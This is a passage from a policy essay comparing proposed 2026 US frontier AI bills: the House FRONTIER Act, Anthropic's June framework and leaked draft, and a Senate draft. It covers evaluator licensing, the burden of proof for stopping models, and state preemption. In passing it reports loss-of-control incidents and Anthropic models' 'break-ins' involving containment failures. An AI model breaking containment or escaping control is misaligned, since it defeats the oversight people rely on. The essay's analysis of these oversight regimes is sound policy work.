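The bill requires evaluators to have a license. To get one, they must submit a plan setting out their tests and how they will keep those tests up to date, and the Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate. An evaluator loses its license if the models it verified fall short, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer ignored its advice. It also loses its license if technological progress makes its methods obsolete.

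That last ground would have helped with the hypothetical virology test of 2028. Once researchers had validated the better test, an evaluator that kept accepting the written quiz would have risked its license, so it would have had a reason to make the developer switch. Congress would not have had to vote again. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could not have required the new test.

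The bill's standard for failure is much less satisfactory. It requires safeguards good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and might enable a disaster costing $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of that disaster is one in 1,000, since the expected harm is $10 billion, but fails if the chance is one in 100, since the expected harm is $100 billion. No evaluator can currently tell those two probabilities apart, so the test is a standard of care whose formula implies more precision than anyone can achieve.

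Two other features could weaken the bill. The Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so if dangerous models come to need less computing to train, the law will not cover some of them. The duty to hire a licensed evaluator begins up to a year after the department licenses its first one, so an administration that disliked the law could delay the whole system by licensing no evaluators. In Anthropic's framework, the six months ran from the law's enactment, which gives officials less opportunity for delay.

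The table compares the June framework with both bills. The information on the leaked draft comes from Bot Mutiny, Rijo and Shakeel Hashim's article *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Most of the last column comes from the text of H.R. 9925.

| | Anthropic's framework (June) | Leaked draft (September) | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
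| Size of developer | $500 million yearly AI revenue, or $1 billion yearly AI research spending | $500 million revenue | $50 million revenue and $1 billion AI spending over three years; for licensed evaluation, $5 billion and $10 billion |
| Who qualifies evaluators | Licensing and ratings suggested | Evaluators certify themselves and register | Commerce Department licenses them |
| Frequency of outside assessment | "Regularly" | Every 180 days | At least every six months |
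| Agency power over standards | Possible, with limits | None over evaluators or what counts as safe | Minimum rules, reviewed yearly |
| Ground for stopping a model | Missing or poor evaluation, or a significant risk | Foreseeable and imminent risk above the thresholds | Government can stop risky models |
| Who decides | Agency or court | Federal court in Washington | Government |
| State frontier AI laws | Override only for a very strong federal regime | Mostly overridden | Mostly overridden |

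The FRONTIER Act is stronger in several ways the table omits. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe one has occurred, while Anthropic's framework allows 15 days. The House bill also counts loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt. Anthropic's framework required death or injury, a condition it had copied from California a few weeks before its own models' break-ins came to light. Penalties reach $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day counts as a separate violation, so a year-long breach could cost $365 million.

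The House bill also handles redactions better than the voluntary arrangements of 2026 did. A company that redacts part of a published report must send the complete version to the Under Secretary. Under that rule, an official could have read the evidence that METR saw but the public didn't.

### The Senate draft

Much less is known about the Senate's bill, because its authors have not released the text. Republicans Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were close to an agreement with Democrat Amy Klobuchar in July. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close*, relaying a report by the political news outlet Punchbowl, disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The company wanted developers to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek or impose injunctions.

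The report rests on unnamed sources, and nobody outside the talks can judge how broad that power was without seeing the text. If the report is accurate, Anthropic was resisting one form of blocking power within weeks of asking for one. The two positions can be reconciled, because the framework had allowed for court enforcement, but a legislator could reasonably find them confusing.

In September, Semafor described the Senate bill as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". Biology is the only one of Anthropic's four risk categories he mentioned. The bill would also cover nuclear threats, which Anthropic's testing duties leave out. It might not cover cyberattacks, the danger that had changed Anthropic's mind, though Cruz may have been giving examples rather than a full list.

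The three proposals also differ in what they would make public. The House bill and Anthropic's draft require published frameworks and reports. The July dispute suggests that the senators' version at that stage required less disclosure than Anthropic wanted. Politico reported in October that some safety groups and Senator Maria Cantwell were holding out for a larger government role in reviewing models.

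### Who has to prove what

The reaction to Anthropic's draft was so hostile that the company "found itself on the defensive" (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*). Hashim (2026) made the fullest criticism in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, arguing that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

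His account of the court procedure supports the first claim well. The Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case that the model was dangerous, separate from anything an evaluator had said. The judge would decide every question "without deference", giving no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft didn't mention the harm of leaving the model in use. A sensible judge would consider that harm anyway, since it is the reason for the petition, but the wording still makes a suspension less likely.

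When the science is immature, the side with the burden of proof usually loses. In the earlier example, tests suggest but don't establish that a model could help a novice. That doubt would keep the model off the market if the developer had to show it was safe enough, but would keep it on the market if the department had to show an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Congress put the burden on drug companies in 1962, and aircraft manufacturers carry it too. Amodei had cited both industries in June and written that models should be blocked if they "do not meet high standards of safety", but Anthropic's draft put the burden on the government.

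It is also odd that Anthropic left the final technical judgment to a court. In 2024 it had objected that state agencies lacked firsthand experience of frontier models. A district judge would have less experience than those agencies, and under the draft could not defer to the evaluators who had examined the system.

Hashim's other main complaint is that the draft sets no standards for evaluators and lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Anthropic had warned about this kind of evaluator shopping in June. There may be too few serious evaluators for a price war to start soon, and groups such as METR have reputations to protect, but mandatory evaluations would attract newcomers with less to lose.

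Hashim did credit the draft with good security provisions, and with ways to handle containment failures and automated AI research that the House bill lacked. Containment was an important issue after July.

### Anthropic's defense

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a long post. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of it and replies point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional offices had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic would like to see in law. Some of Amodei's newer ideas about pacing the development of frontier models were not ready to be written into a bill.

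Cimino wrote that the power to block a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses it. He compared the procedure with the way courts handle urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants. The comparison is partly fair, since the government also goes to a district court over imminent dangers under American workplace law. Mowshowitz replied that under that law a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer, and that workplace accidents cause limited harm, unlike a permanent loss of control over AI. He wanted the government to stop the model before arguing the case in court.

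Mowshowitz added that the evaluator, whom the developer picks, would probably provide the government's only view inside the company. That makes the requirement for a separate government case especially hard to meet, because the department would have no independent way to collect the evidence it needs.

Cimino also said that the draft would not replace other national security powers or export controls. That is hard to reconcile with the draft's ban, as Politico quoted it, on suspension by any other agency or officer. A court might read the two consistently, but a bill on this subject shouldn't leave the question open. The draft's critics and Anthropic do agree that telephone orders are a bad way to stop models.

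Fear of abuse is a reasonable ground for wanting a court involved, and Anthropic had more cause for that fear in October than in June. Hashim thought the draft clearly came from a company protecting itself after a capricious government had targeted it. But fearing officials' motives is different from doubting what they can know, and Cimino's defense of the blocking procedure relied on the first and hardly addressed the second. The two concerns also call for different remedies. Equal treatment of rival companies and a fast appeal, both of which Anthropic had suggested in June, protect against political favoritism without requiring proof of an imminent catastrophe.

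Cimino noted that the thresholds came from California law and agreed that it was probably time to revisit them. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported only one firm promise, to rewrite the language on state law because it was "not precise enough". Cimino said the new text would make clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer can shut its models down.

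### The deferral charge after the turn

The timing of the June proposals counts against the critics' charge of indefinite delay. They came about 22 months after the August 2024 letter, slightly sooner than the two to three years it had forecast. A company that was stalling could have pointed to the state of the science and waited. Anthropic also promised substantial financial backing for its proposal.

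Anthropic's 2026 turn doesn't exactly match the forecast, which was about prescriptive rules, because the framework contains almost none. Anthropic changed its position on testing, outside scrutiny and enforcement, but not on who chooses the safeguards. Keeping that position is defensible for filters and for tests of loss of control, where nobody could write a good rule. It is harder to defend for the security of model weights, where a legislature could already set a minimum level and Anthropic's framework sets none.

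The leaked draft revives a narrower form of the charge. According to Hashim, it would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. It would also have overridden the state laws that might have filled the gap, and kept state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Only a new act of Congress could then have tightened the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, objected that a law overriding the states should at least set up a federal system that can evolve.

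Anthropic's reasoning from 2024 is the best argument against this part of the draft. If statutes are hard to correct and test methods go out of date within months, then a statute that only Congress can update is about the worst way to regulate the field. A legislature can respond to immature science by leaving requirements out, but it then needs a way to add them later. The FRONTIER Act has one, as did the June framework, under which an agency could keep guidance current and review at least yearly which developers the law covers.

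How much weight the draft deserves is debatable. It was an unfinished negotiating text that Anthropic had not meant to publish, and some members of Congress won't support any AI bill that leaves state law alone. But the company's spokesperson didn't disown it, and lobbyists rarely open a negotiation by asking for less than they want. Cimino's promise to preserve the states' role in setting evaluator standards would repair part of the damage, but the federal agency would still be unable to learn from what the evaluators find.

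The charge of permanent delay therefore fails for testing and outside scrutiny. It still has force against Anthropic's position on standards, because in October the company was circulating a text under which no federal agency would ever have decided what was safe enough.

### The bills at the end of 2026

None of the three proposals had become law when Politico reported on them in October. The House had referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce and its Science committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan showed no further action by early September. The senators were still negotiating. Anthropic's draft had no sponsor, and Politico did not say whether anyone planned to introduce it.

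The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Supporters would have to reintroduce the bill in a new Congress, and the laws of California, New York and Illinois would stay in force in the meantime.
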